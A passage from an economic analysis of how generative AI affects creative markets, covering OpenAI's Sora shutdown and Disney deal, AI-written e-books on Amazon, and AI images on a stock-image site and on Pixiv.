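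Tool makers can also converge because most of their customers want the same thing. Let ρ be the best model's lead among the main group of users and Γ the largest difference between it and any other model among everyone else. It is then stable for all tool makers to offer that model once the main group's share of users reaches

1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ)

If Γ and ρ are equal, the threshold is two thirds. Wei and colleagues leave out prices, so their model cannot be used to estimate what creators would pay. But it gives a reason why a market with many tools could still produce similar work, which makes the people who sell that work easier to replace.

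### The Sora deal and its collapse

Power over access is harder for competition to remove, because a tool maker can withdraw a product at any time. In September 2025, OpenAI released the Sora app, which let users put themselves into short generated videos and share them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but OpenAI later decided to discontinue it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

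In December 2025 OpenAI and Disney announced a three-year agreement. Under the terms Disney published, users would be able to make videos with over 200 Disney-owned characters, including some from Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. All were animated figures, creatures or masked characters, and the licence did not cover actors' likenesses or voices. Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. Disney would also become a major customer of OpenAI, invest $1 billion in its shares and receive warrants to buy more later.

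Disney's deal with OpenAI was entirely in warrants, with no cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney was prepared to trade the use of its characters for a stake in a model developer. Its announcement mentions no payment to the fans whose videos would appear on Disney+.

Sora's downloads had already fallen by 45% by January 2026. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal, daily users peaked at about a million and then fell by more than half, and Sora lost roughly $1 million a day. With fewer than 500,000 daily users, the loss came to more than $2 per user per day, or over $60 a month, which is more than three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. Some of the loss may have come from development. But each clip took minutes to generate and far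 more processing than text or images, so a larger audience could have increased the loss instead of spreading the training cost over more users.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model for coding and business products and cancelled training runs for new video models. Axios reports that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power at the time. During a shortage, film-makers compete with banks and software companies for the same chips, and those customers bring a developer more money. Control of computing power therefore influences creative work in a way that subscription prices don't reflect, because a developer can close a creative tool when other customers' demand for its chips is growing.

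People who relied on Sora had little warning that OpenAI would close it. On 12 March 2026 OpenAI expanded the Sora API, which lets other companies' software use the model, and on 19 March it added a video editor, as TechInformed (2026) reports. On the evening of 23 March, Disney and OpenAI staff met to work on a Sora project. Disney's team learned 30 minutes afterwards that OpenAI was dropping the product, according to CGTN (2026). OpenAI announced the closure the next day.

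The Disney agreement had never closed, and no money had changed hands. Disney's December announcement had said that the deal still depended on final contracts and board approvals. In Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown*, the lawyer Michael Traube argued that OpenAI was not obliged to warn Disney. He also suggested that OpenAI might have delayed the paperwork once Sora's shutdown seemed likely, but offered no direct evidence.

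According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026), the app and website closed on 26 April, and the API was to follow on 24 September. Software companies that had built products on Sora had six months to move to another model. Users could export their videos but lost any audience they had built inside the app.

Disney soon found other partners. In August it agreed to let TikTok users make short videos with its characters (CBS News, 2026, *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*). Some of the videos will appear on Disney+ (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). In November Disney signed a multi-year agreement under which Adobe will help it develop AI models trained on Disney's own works. *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) reports that Disney's theme park design division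 already uses Adobe's system to turn hand drawings into concept art.

Disney could replace OpenAI within months because only Disney can supply its characters and several companies can provide the technology. Disney's arrangement with Adobe may also leave it less exposed than a fan or small studio that relies on a standard subscription. How much the arrangement protects Disney depends on whether it can keep using the custom models if the partnership ends.

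Sora may return. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to hand it to a new company, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese account of a story in The Information. The company's founders are the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and Dropbox's former finance chief Sujay Jaswa. They want to sell Sora as a professional tool for film production. The two sides had not agreed on terms or on whether the company would get the model's weights. The company also plans to train its own video models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. When a large developer leaves a market, its staff can become new competitors. Meanwhile, xAI and Google continued to develop video models, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

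### Rules about what creators can make

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, block subjects or names, and change these rules without asking users. The Disney agreement would have let Sora users make a cartoon with Darth Vader for as long as the licence lasted. A fan filmmaker who built a series on that licence would have depended on both Disney and OpenAI, either of which could have ended the permission.

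Competition between AI tools gives creators a way around content restrictions only if the tools have different rules. Developers face similar pressure from copyright owners, app stores and advertisers, so several may refuse the same request. A creator who works with difficult subjects could then find no tool that will do the job, despite having many suppliers. Open-weight models help more with this problem than with high prices, because someone who runs a model at home can usually remove its filters. Copyright law and the distributing platform's rules still apply to the result.

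### Companies that own several layers

Google operates at every stage from chips to YouTube. Its cloud sales grew 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, also develops leading video models.

Such integration can make tools cheaper. Suppose that 100 − p thousand creators subscribe to a tool when it costs p dollars a month, that serving them costs nothing, and that one developer supplies the only tool maker. The developer earns most by charging the tool maker $50 per subscriber. The tool maker adds its own margin and charges $75, so 25,000 people subscribe. If a single company owned both, it would charge $50 and have 50,000 subscribers, and total profit would rise from $1.875 million to $2.5 million a month. Economists call the extra mark-up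 that separate companies add double marginalization. Removing it brings a large benefit only where both companies have market power, because competition among developers and among tool makers already keeps both margins small.

The risk for creators is that an integrated company can use its position in one layer to gain an advantage in another. CNBC reported in 2025 that Google trains its Gemini and Veo models on some YouTube videos and that uploaders cannot opt out. A developer without a video platform would have to license such material or collect it in ways that might bring lawsuits. Uploaders could avoid Google's training by leaving YouTube, but they would lose their audience. Google's power over uploaders therefore helps it develop models, even if its video tools face strong competition.

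Google has to negotiate with the large studios. It has asked Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery for licences to train on their films but has not reached an agreement, according to 中财网's *谷歌游说好莱坞授权IP用AI 影视产业合作新增长点* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Google has invested $75 million in the independent studio A24 to develop AI tools with it, and it could offer the large studios a share of YouTube's advertising revenue from videos that use their characters. A studio can refuse and keep its films out of the training data, but a film-maker who uploads a short film to YouTube has already accepted Google's terms.

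## How AI changed the sale of books

An author who drafts a novel with AI may pay a model developer only $20 a month, but still has to find readers. Most look on Amazon, which has about two thirds of the world's e-book sales. Two research teams have measured changes there since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Reimers and Waldfogel counted new e-books of every kind and found a small gain for readers and no sign that established authors were publishing less. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked daily sales of self-published genre fiction and concluded that AI books reduce what other books earn. Both findings can be true, because authors can publish as many books as before and earn less from each.

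### Three times as many new books

Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's advanced search to count new English-language e-books in 30 categories for every month from 2020 to 2025. Amazon listed about 100,000 new titles a month until mid-2022 and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases rose 9.1-fold for travel books, 5.3-fold for self-help, 3.1-fold for romance and only 1.3-fold for literature and fiction.

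Most of this surge did not show up in official records at first. US copyright registrations barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new ISBNs fell in 2024, because many people who publish on Amazon neither register copyright nor use ISBNs. The surge appeared in ISBN records in 2025, when self-published titles registered with Bowker rose by 38.7% to more than 3.5 million, as Chakrabarty and colleagues note.

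Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many new books contained AI text by running 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through the detector Pangram. They counted a book as an AI book unless Pangram classified the whole preview as human. Only about 5% of the previews mixed human and AI text. The AI share of releases was close to zero through 2022, then reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. Release counts provide a rough check that doesn't rely on the detector. Releases averaged about 107,000 a month in 2022, so if every release above that level were an AI book, AI books would make up 64% of a month with 300,000 releases.

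### Ratings as a measure of readers

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings instead. They picked ten random pages of 16 search results for each category and month, and collected ratings for 331,360 books. They weighted the sample to represent all ten million e-books released over the six years.

Older books have had more time to collect ratings. To correct for this, Reimers and Waldfogel recorded the ratings in February and again in April 2026, worked out how fast they grow at each age, and projected every book forward to six years after release:

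r̃ = r × exp(g_τ + … + g_72)

where r is the number of ratings at age τ months and each g is the typical growth rate in a later month. If books usually collect a quarter of their six-year total in the first six months, a six-month-old book with ten ratings counts as having 40.

Ratings are an imperfect measure of sales. For e-books published between 2017 and 2020, the correlation between ratings and estimated sales (both in logarithms) was about 0.6 after seven months, so ratings explained roughly a third of the variation in sales. About half of the sampled books had no ratings, and for these the projection uses the average for unrated books of the same age. Buyers might also be less likely to rate AI books than other books, so Reimers and Waldfogel checked Amazon's sales ranks. AI books did worse on those too.

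### More middling books and no better bestsellers

In a category where releases doubled, the average new book's usage, measured by projected ratings, fell by about 35% relative to other categories. But the number of moderately popular books increased. At a given rank below about 600th in a category and month, a doubling of releases was associated with about 2.3 times as many ratings. Ratings for the top 200 books did not detectably change.

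This matches the theoretical case in which releases rise while average quality falls. If the leading 200 books have as many readers as before and the books below them have more, the leading books' share of reading has fallen. Income may therefore have spread a little more evenly across titles, though ratings cannot show who earned it.

The result for the top ranks is based on little data. A random 160 books from a month with 10,000 releases will contain only about three of its top 200. Reimers and Waldfogel partly addressed this in the January 2026 version of their paper by collecting another 263,872 books at chosen rank positions, and they got similar results for the ranks as a whole. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, a Justified Posteriors podcast episode about that version, economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss a possible reason for the missing bestsellers. AI may make it easier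 to write a good-enough book but harder to write an exceptional one, because it makes books more alike.

### Weak books or weak authors

AI books from 2023 to 2025 had 61% fewer projected ratings than other books released in the same month and category, and were rated about 0.2 stars lower. To find out whether AI or its users caused the gap, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books published between 2008 and 2025 in eight subcategories, including romantasy, mysteries with women detectives, world history and US travel. They then ran AI detection on 9,120 recent books from a sample of authors.

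More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by earlier authors. Among the earlier authors, those who had been least popular used AI most. The table compares books containing AI text with all other books, then with other books by the same author.

| Year of release | AI books' shortfall in ratings, all authors | Shortfall within the same author's work |
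|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% | 35% |
| 2024 | 84% | 30% |
| 2025 | 78% | 29% |

Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. Authors who published both kinds of book in 2025 still got about 29% fewer ratings for their AI books. The overall gap shrank each year. An author's experience with earlier AI books made no clear difference, which suggests that better models explain more of the improvement than practice does.

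Reimers and Waldfogel also tested for crowding out. They grouped authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 by the month of their first book and tracked each group's output, adjusting for authors' tendency to publish less as their careers go on. Output was steady until mid-2023 and rose above its earlier level from 2024. The latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), adds that these authors kept up their output of books without AI, so the extra books were mostly AI books.

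### A gain for readers that shrank from 21% to 7%

The January version of the paper did not use AI detection. Reimers and Waldfogel compared the 3.6 million books released in 2020–2022 with the 6.7 million released in 2023–2025 and attributed the whole difference to AI. They estimated that consumer surplus was 21% higher in the later period and would be 53% higher if releases settled at three times their old level. If the number of books had stayed the same, it would have fallen by 13% because the average book was worse. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which summarizes that design, gives 5% and 10% instead of 21% and 53% and does not explain the difference.

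The May revision instead compares each year's new books with the same year's books minus the AI ones. This is a better test, because about four million of the 6.7 million later books contained no detected AI text, and people would probably have written most of them anyway. Reimers and Waldfogel use a nested logit model, which adds to the logit model a number, σ, for how much more readily readers swap one book for another than give up buying a book. Surplus is proportional to

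ln(1 + (Σⱼ exp(δⱼ/(1 − σ)))^(1−σ))

When σ is zero, this is the ordinary logit model. As σ approaches 1, books become interchangeable and an extra one adds almost nothing. They set σ at 0.443, based on their earlier research on book reviews.

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | Gain in surplus from AI books | Implied share of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.4% | 1% |
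| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 3.3% | 6% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 7.2% | 12% |

The last column follows from the model, in which removing books with a share a of all reading multiplies surplus by (1 − a)^(1−σ) if new books make up a small part of what people could spend their time on. Solving for a gives 12% in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel's other values of σ change that year's gain to 3.2% or 9.8% but imply the same 12%. More than half of the year's new books therefore attracted about an eighth of the reading.

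The model also implies that AI books took readers from other authors. At σ = 0.443, a little under half of the AI books' readers would otherwise have read another new book, so books made without AI would have had about 6% more readers in 2025 if the AI books had not existed. That figure depends on an assumed σ, not on observed sales, but it means that even the more favourable study is consistent with some dilution.

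### The same market measured in sales

Chakrabarty and colleagues had actual sales figures from a database of daily Amazon sales, prices and ranks, supplied by one of the five biggest publishers. The database covers at least 95% of e-book copies sold. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out titles that never ranked better than 1.5 million, and followed sales until the end of June 2026. The sample contained 14,419 books, about 60% of them romances of some kind.

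They obtained the full text of every book and used Pangram to check it in short passages. They classified books with no flagged passages as having no AI text, books with up to 25% of passages flagged as having light AI text, and the rest as having substantial AI text. To compare old and new releases fairly, they measured sales from pre-orders to 90 days after publication.

| | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the 5% that sold best |
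|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as one with none. Changing the 25% cutoff for substantial AI text makes little difference. AI books make up 24.9% of titles and 15.2% of revenue with a 10% cutoff, and 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue with a 50% cutoff.

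The shortfall is close to the one Reimers and Waldfogel found with ratings, but their AI share of new titles, 53% in 2025, is far higher. Their count includes books that nobody buys, as well as travel guides and computing manuals, where AI is most common. Romance and other fiction are among the categories with less AI. The detection methods also differ. Checking a 1,000-word preview misses AI text later in the book. Checking a whole novel in hundreds of passages can overcount AI use, because a single false alarm moves a human book out of the "no AI" group. If the detector wrongly flagged one passage in 2,500, about a tenth of human novels with 250 passages would count as containing light AI text.

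The share of the sample's sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. These books also make up 20% of titles, but that figure is an average over more than three years, and they were a much larger share of recent releases than of early ones. The matching percentages therefore don't mean that AI books now sell as well as other books.

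Books with AI text also reached the upper ranks. Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 best-ranked books in their sample for each genre every week. By mid-2026, books with light or substantial AI text held about 40% of these places, and books with substantial AI text made up 31% of the new arrivals. Because the lists cover only sampled books, they reach further down the market than Amazon's own top 25.

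### Does the evidence show dilution?

Chakrabarty and colleagues define dilution as a fall in the revenue each book earns, and in the market share of books without AI, as AI books fill the catalogue. From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of released books in the sample grew 38.3-fold, and the number that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold. Copies sold grew only 7.3-fold and revenue 8.9-fold.

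These multiples are weak evidence, because the sample contains no books published before 2023 and so starts from almost nothing. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, each earning $100 in its first quarter on sale and half of the previous quarter's revenue in each later one. Total revenue is $10,000 in the first quarter. By the thirteenth, 1,300 books are on sale and total revenue is about $20,000, so revenue per book on sale has fallen by 85%, although each new book earns as much as the first ones did. In the actual sample, revenue per selling book fell by about 54%, so the ageing of the catalogue could explain the whole drop. Revenue also grew faster than copies sold, so the average price per copy rose by about a fifth and had not been dragged down by cheap AI books.

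Comparing sales over each book's first 90 days is a better test because the books are the same age. Revenue per book in that period fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text. The result for books with no AI text is the strongest evidence in the study, because many poorly selling AI books can lower the average for all books without directly affecting the average for books that contain no AI text.

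The exception was the group that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI books appeared latest and were least common. Revenue per book without AI rose by 35% there, which is consistent with AI having lowered revenue in other genres. But one genre is a small control group, and a shift in readers' tastes from thrillers to fantasy over those two years would have produced the same pattern without any AI books.

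Revenue per book rose in 2024 for books with no, light and substantial AI text, even though AI books were spreading that year, and fell below its 2023 level only in 2025. A steady flow of AI books would not cause a rise and then a fall unless something else, such as demand for e-books, was also changing. The group of authors without AI text may also have changed. If some popular authors began using AI in 2025, their sales would have moved to another group, lowering the average for the remaining authors even if no author lost readers.

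Reimers and Waldfogel's data seem to contradict the fall, since typical usage of books without AI stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025. The results may differ because the studies average differently. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithm of ratings, which mostly reflects ordinary books, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues divide total revenue by the number of books, which gives bestsellers a large weight. If nine books earn $100 each and a bestseller's revenue drops from $9,100 to $5,100, average revenue across the ten falls by 40% but the logarithmic average falls by only about 6%. A loss at the top of genre fiction could therefore have little effect on the average of the ratings.

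Books without AI held 88% of the top-25 places in the months and genres with the fewest AI releases and 63% in those with the most. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a group with more titles will hold more places even if each title has the same chance. The study also has no data from before ChatGPT, so there is no record in it of what self-published authors earned without AI competition. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associations. Revenue per new book fell in most of these genres between 2023 and 2025. Competition from AI books is a plausible cause, but how much of the fall it explains is unknown.

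### Kindle Unlimited

AI books did relatively better in genres where more titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the genres with the most and the fewest such titles, adjusting for the month and for how many AI books each genre had. In the genres with the most, books with no AI text had a smaller lead over books with substantial AI text, by 8.5 percentage points in share of sales and 8.4 points in share of revenue.

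Subscribers have less reason than buyers to avoid an unknown author, because they can return a bad novel and borrow another at no extra cost, while a reader who bought it for $5 has lost the money. The service had more than five million titles in 2025, up from 600,000 at its launch in 2014. Amazon sets the size of the fund that pays authors and divides it by pages read, so every page of an AI book that a subscriber reads leaves less for other authors, the same kind of dilution as in the example of songs on a streaming service.

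The evidence is weaker than the reasoning. The study has only eight groups of genres, and its comparison leaves out those in the middle. Readers who like subscriptions may also read fastest and mind AI least, in which case the service attracts the audience for AI books but doesn't create it. The sales data do not separate borrowed books from bought ones. The study calculates revenue as copies multiplied by price, so it can't show what authors received from the fund.

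### Authors who publish by the hundred

In the eight subcategories Reimers and Waldfogel tracked, each year's tenth most prolific author published about 20 books until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. Publishing many books did not by itself attract many readers, and one author with 456 titles had 37 ratings in total. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale, some of which have never sold a copy. He aims to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows. Coral Hart reportedly released 200 romance novels in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per title.

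Chakrabarty and colleagues examined 824 author names that had appeared on at least one book with substantial AI text. More than half did not appear on another in the following months. Of the 385 that did, 287 appeared on more books a month than before, although any further book counts as an increase for names with no earlier books in the data. The most productive quarter of the 385 accounted for 60.5% of the later AI books, and the Gini coefficient was 0.48.

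These figures measure the number of books, not income, and they understate how concentrated production is. Hart used 21 pen names, so if the 200 novels were spread evenly among them, the data would show 21 authors with about ten books each.

The most successful AI authors did not depend on publishing many books. The highest-earning author name brought in $1.7 million in a year from eight titles, before Amazon's commission. The best-selling book earned $643,000 on 80,431 copies, and each of the top 15 earned at least $220,000. Chakrabarty and colleagues' argument that AI changes the market through scale and not quality fits the total number of AI books well, but not the books that made the most money, which many readers chose to buy.

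The bestselling AI books also shared more unusual phrases with older books than bestsellers written without AI did. A phrase counted as unusual if it had five or more words and appeared in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books without AI, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. Among AI bestsellers, overlap rose with revenue, but there is only marginal evidence that this pattern differs from that of human bestsellers. Overlap does not show that a model copied any particular book, and the high figure for human bestsellers suggests that formula is part of what genre readers buy.

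### Readers, authors and Amazon

Readers gained modestly. The 7.2% applies to the year's new e-books and leaves out everything already on sale, so the gain is a smaller fraction of what people get from reading as a whole. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) notes that many people read mysteries and romances of middling quality, where AI adds the most choice, and describes this as a modest gain if readers can easily ignore the poor books. Reimers and Waldfogel's model assumes that readers can do so. Star ratings help, but none of the books that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed whether it contained AI text. A reader who objects to AI text on principle but unknowingly buys such a book loses something the model does not measure.

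Established authors as a group publish more than they did before, and those with the largest followings use AI least. But an author who writes thrillers or romances without AI probably earned less from a new book in 2025 than a similar author did in 2023, though neither study tracked the same people's earnings over time. Authors who depend on Kindle Unlimited may be most at risk.

New authors can now publish a book much more easily than they can sell it. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in January that a book ranked 1,000th in its category and month sells a median of 57 copies in five years, or $128 at $2.25 a copy. A few newcomers do far better, and AI gives weaker writers a chance they would not have had. But authors who debuted after 2022 were less likely than earlier ones to write a book that ranked among a month's 500 most popular. Success on Amazon may also be less likely to lead to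 a publishing contract if the book contains AI text. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it.

Amazon has the safest position, although neither study examined its accounts. It usually takes 30% of the price whether or not AI wrote the book, which would be about $510,000 of the $1.7 million. When subscribers read AI books, the fund for authors need not grow, so other authors bear the cost. With 300,000 new e-books a month, readers also depend more than before on Amazon's search results and rankings to find books worth buying.

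## How AI changed markets for images

AI books reached every Kindle genre, so researchers had no AI-free genre to compare them with. Image markets do allow such comparisons. One large stock-image site allowed AI images in some categories but not others, and the first popular generator of anime-style pictures could draw single illustrations but not comics. In both cases, artists who did not use AI fared worse. It is harder to establish whether the average seller also earned less.

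### A site that let AI into some categories

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest sites where journalists, bloggers and businesses buy ready-made pictures. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. Every image costs the same, and the artist receives 33% of the net price, so on a $30 plan that covers ten images, an artist earns about $1 a month for each image the subscriber uses. The sellers are mostly individuals or groups of two or three, according to Goldberg, quoted in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), but some firms offer tens of thousands of images.

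In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label AI images or risk losing their accounts. For copyright reasons, the site did not allow AI images of real brands. Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market and compared ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand keywords, such as "Starbucks". Their difference-in-differences study covers 3.3 million images and 62,000 artists.

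From the seventh month after the announcement, ordinary keywords had 88% more active sellers, but about 23% fewer sellers of non-AI images, than if they had followed the same trend as brand keywords. New images rose by 78% and sales by 39%, while sales of non-AI images fell. Because prices were fixed, sellers could not respond by charging less. They could only make more images, make different ones or leave.

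### Sales per seller

Average sales per seller fell by 22%, because sales rose by 48% while the number of sellers rose by 88%. Goldberg and Lam report that sales rose by 39% and the number of images by 78%, but those figures read changes in logarithms as percentages. A change of 0.786 in the logarithm multiplies the number of images by e^0.786, or 2.19, which is a rise of 119%. The published sales figure would imply that sales per seller fell by about a quarter.

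Goldberg has since presented a revised study, with an abstract in Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). The abstract gives a smaller increase in sellers and a much larger increase in sales than the earlier version, which reverses the result.

| Change relative to brand keywords | 2025 paper, corrected | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
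| Sellers of non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |
| Implied sales per seller | −22% | +24% |
| Implied non-AI sales per non-AI seller | −12% | +1% |

The implied figures combine estimates that Goldberg and Lam made separately, and they give every keyword equal weight regardless of size. Suppose a keyword with ten sellers and ten sales grows to 40 sellers and 20 sales, while one with 100 of each doesn't change. Averaging the two keywords' log changes gives a 29% fall in sales per seller, but the fall across both keywords combined is only 14%. The 2025 estimates also imply that AI made about 63% of new images, but Goldberg and Lam counted 36%.

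The sales data also record only whether an image had ever sold, not when or how many times, so an image with 100 buyers counts as one sale. Goldberg and Lam assume that each image that sold did so in its first month. When they spread sales over later months instead, the overall gain in the 2025 paper shrinks from 48% to 13%, and the implied fall in sales per seller grows to 40%. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the average seller gained or lost.

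In the revised estimates, the non-AI sellers who stayed in the market sold about as many images on average as non-AI sellers had before, although they produced about 20% more. Goldberg and Lam find that the sellers who left were mostly making weaker images. If so, their departure should have raised average sales even if no remaining seller sold more. The flat average therefore suggests that many of those who stayed sold less.

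Sellers who used AI made about 40% more sales each than those who didn't, assuming nobody sold both AI and non-AI images. From a baseline of 100 sellers and 100 sales, the revised estimates show a rise to 147 sellers and 182 sales. Non-AI sellers account for 71 of those sellers and 72 of those sales, which leaves 76 AI users with 110 sales.

If the site's income rises with sales, it gained in both versions. It takes two thirds of each sale whether the money goes to many sellers or few. At $3 an image, 100 sales bring the site $201 and the artists $99. The site receives $297 from 148 sales and $366 from 182. But when subscribers use more of an allowance they have already paid for, the site receives no new money and still has to pay artists for the extra images. Its gain depends on how many new subscriptions the AI images attracted, which neither version reports.

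### Concentration among stock-image sellers

Goldberg and Lam also calculated each keyword's HHI from artists' sales over 12 months. The average was about 1,200, and the arrival of AI images did not measurably change it. If all sellers had equal sales, nearly doubling their number would have cut the HHI almost in half. Since it stayed the same, sales must have become less equal, probably because many of the newcomers sold little or nothing.

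Among non-AI images alone, the HHI rose by 539 points from a base of about 1,400, which would take an average keyword past the US threshold for high concentration. Buyers who insist on images made without AI now have fewer sellers to choose from. For other buyers, AI sellers replaced the lost competition. Still, artists cannot raise the price, and a high HHI for one keyword gives them little power because these markets are very small, with about ten active sellers a month, and many artists sell under several keywords.

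In Goldberg and Lam's estimates, AI added most to niche subjects but took more sales from human-made images in popular ones. In keywords with fewer than 374 images before the change, the number of new images rose by 163%, while the number of new non-AI images fell by 13%. Non-AI sales fell by 23% in these keywords and by 38% in larger ones. The estimates imply that non-AI work still made up about a third of new images in the small keywords, compared with about 41% in the larger ones, although Goldberg and Lam write that production in niche markets tipped almost completely to AI.

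Photographers who sell pictures of people had some protection from AI competition. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognizable in an image, and a seller may struggle to provide one for a generated face that resembles a real person. Keywords whose images mostly show people gained more AI images than other keywords but lost a slightly smaller share of their non-AI sellers (20%, compared with 24%).

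The number of non-AI sellers eventually fell by 22%, but it had already fallen by 16% in the six months between the announcement and the new policy, before AI images on the site could have caused the decline. Some artists may have left in protest or because they expected to lose sales. Some buyers may have begun to generate their own pictures, which would reduce demand for pictures of tennis balls more than for pictures of branded goods. These lost sales would not appear as sales of AI images on the site, so Goldberg and Lam's data can't separate them from artists' own decisions to leave.

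The two versions also differ on variety. The 2025 paper found that AI images made the selection more varied, but the revised abstract describes them as heavily clustered around similar characteristics, with non-AI artists moving into niches. The revised description fits the experiments in which people using the same AI tools produced more similar work.

### Illustrators' lost attention on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). Viewers can look at illustrations for free, and artists earn money from this audience by selling subscriptions to additional work, taking paid requests or selling printed books elsewhere. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses data on more than ten million posts to measure what happened after the company NovelAI launched an image generator for anime-style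 pictures on 3 October 2022, at $10 a month.

One study compared 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists, all of whom had posted before NovelAI launched its image generator. A comic needs the same character in every panel, but the generator changed details such as clothing from one picture to the next. A month after the launch, AI made about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics. The comic artists therefore give an idea of what illustrators would have done without the generator.

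Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The gap between commercial illustrators and commercial comic artists was 14.3%. Illustrators counted as commercial if more than half of their posts linked to a site where they earned money. They did not cut their output more than other illustrators did, but commercial comic artists posted about 12% more after the launch relative to other comic artists, which widened the gap. The wider gap could mean that commercial illustrators lost a chance to expand, or that something unrelated to AI encouraged commercial comic artists to post more.

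The most productive 1% of illustrators, who had posted more than 12 pictures a month on average, reduced their uploads by about 15%, more than any other group. The least productive half posted about 7% more, which Kim and colleagues suggest may be because AI helped some of them with sketches. Output among established illustrators therefore became slightly less concentrated. Studies of only popular artists have found declines of 21% to 38%, which would overstate the effect on illustrators in general.

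Fewer than 0.5% of established illustrators switched to making mostly AI pictures, a figure that excludes those who used AI only for sketches or touching up. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted almost 90% of the AI pictures. The 23,000 newcomers who worked mainly with AI each uploaded about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as the average established illustrator.

Kim and colleagues measured attention by the number of bookmarks a post gained each month, using the dates Pixiv records. Viewers bookmark a picture to save it to their own collection. After the launch, illustrations gained 28.5% to 32.4% fewer bookmarks a month than they would have if they had followed the same trend as comics. If an illustrator also posted 10% less, their new bookmarks would fall by more than a third, though this again combines separate estimates.

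Among posts up to three months old, AI illustrations gained an average of 63 bookmarks a month and other illustrations gained 75. The AI illustrations were nearly as popular as the others and competed for the same viewing time, unlike the poor books that readers can skip in Reimers and Waldfogel's model. This spread attention more thinly, and probably income too, since illustrators need an audience before they can sell subscriptions.

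### Competition within a franchise

Most art on Pixiv shows characters from existing games, comics and films, and AI pictures were far more common in some franchises than in others. For each of 56 franchises, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the game *Genshin Impact* and close to zero for the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Possible reasons include how much training material exists for a franchise and how strictly its owner enforces copyright.

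The more AI pictures a franchise attracted, the more attention its other illustrations lost. Illustrations in a franchise with a ratio of 0.5 would gain an estimated 45% fewer bookmarks than those in a franchise with a ratio of zero. Uploads would be only about 7% lower, and that result is statistically weak (p = 0.075). Uploads presumably fell much less than bookmarks because many illustrators draw for pleasure or hope that viewers will return.

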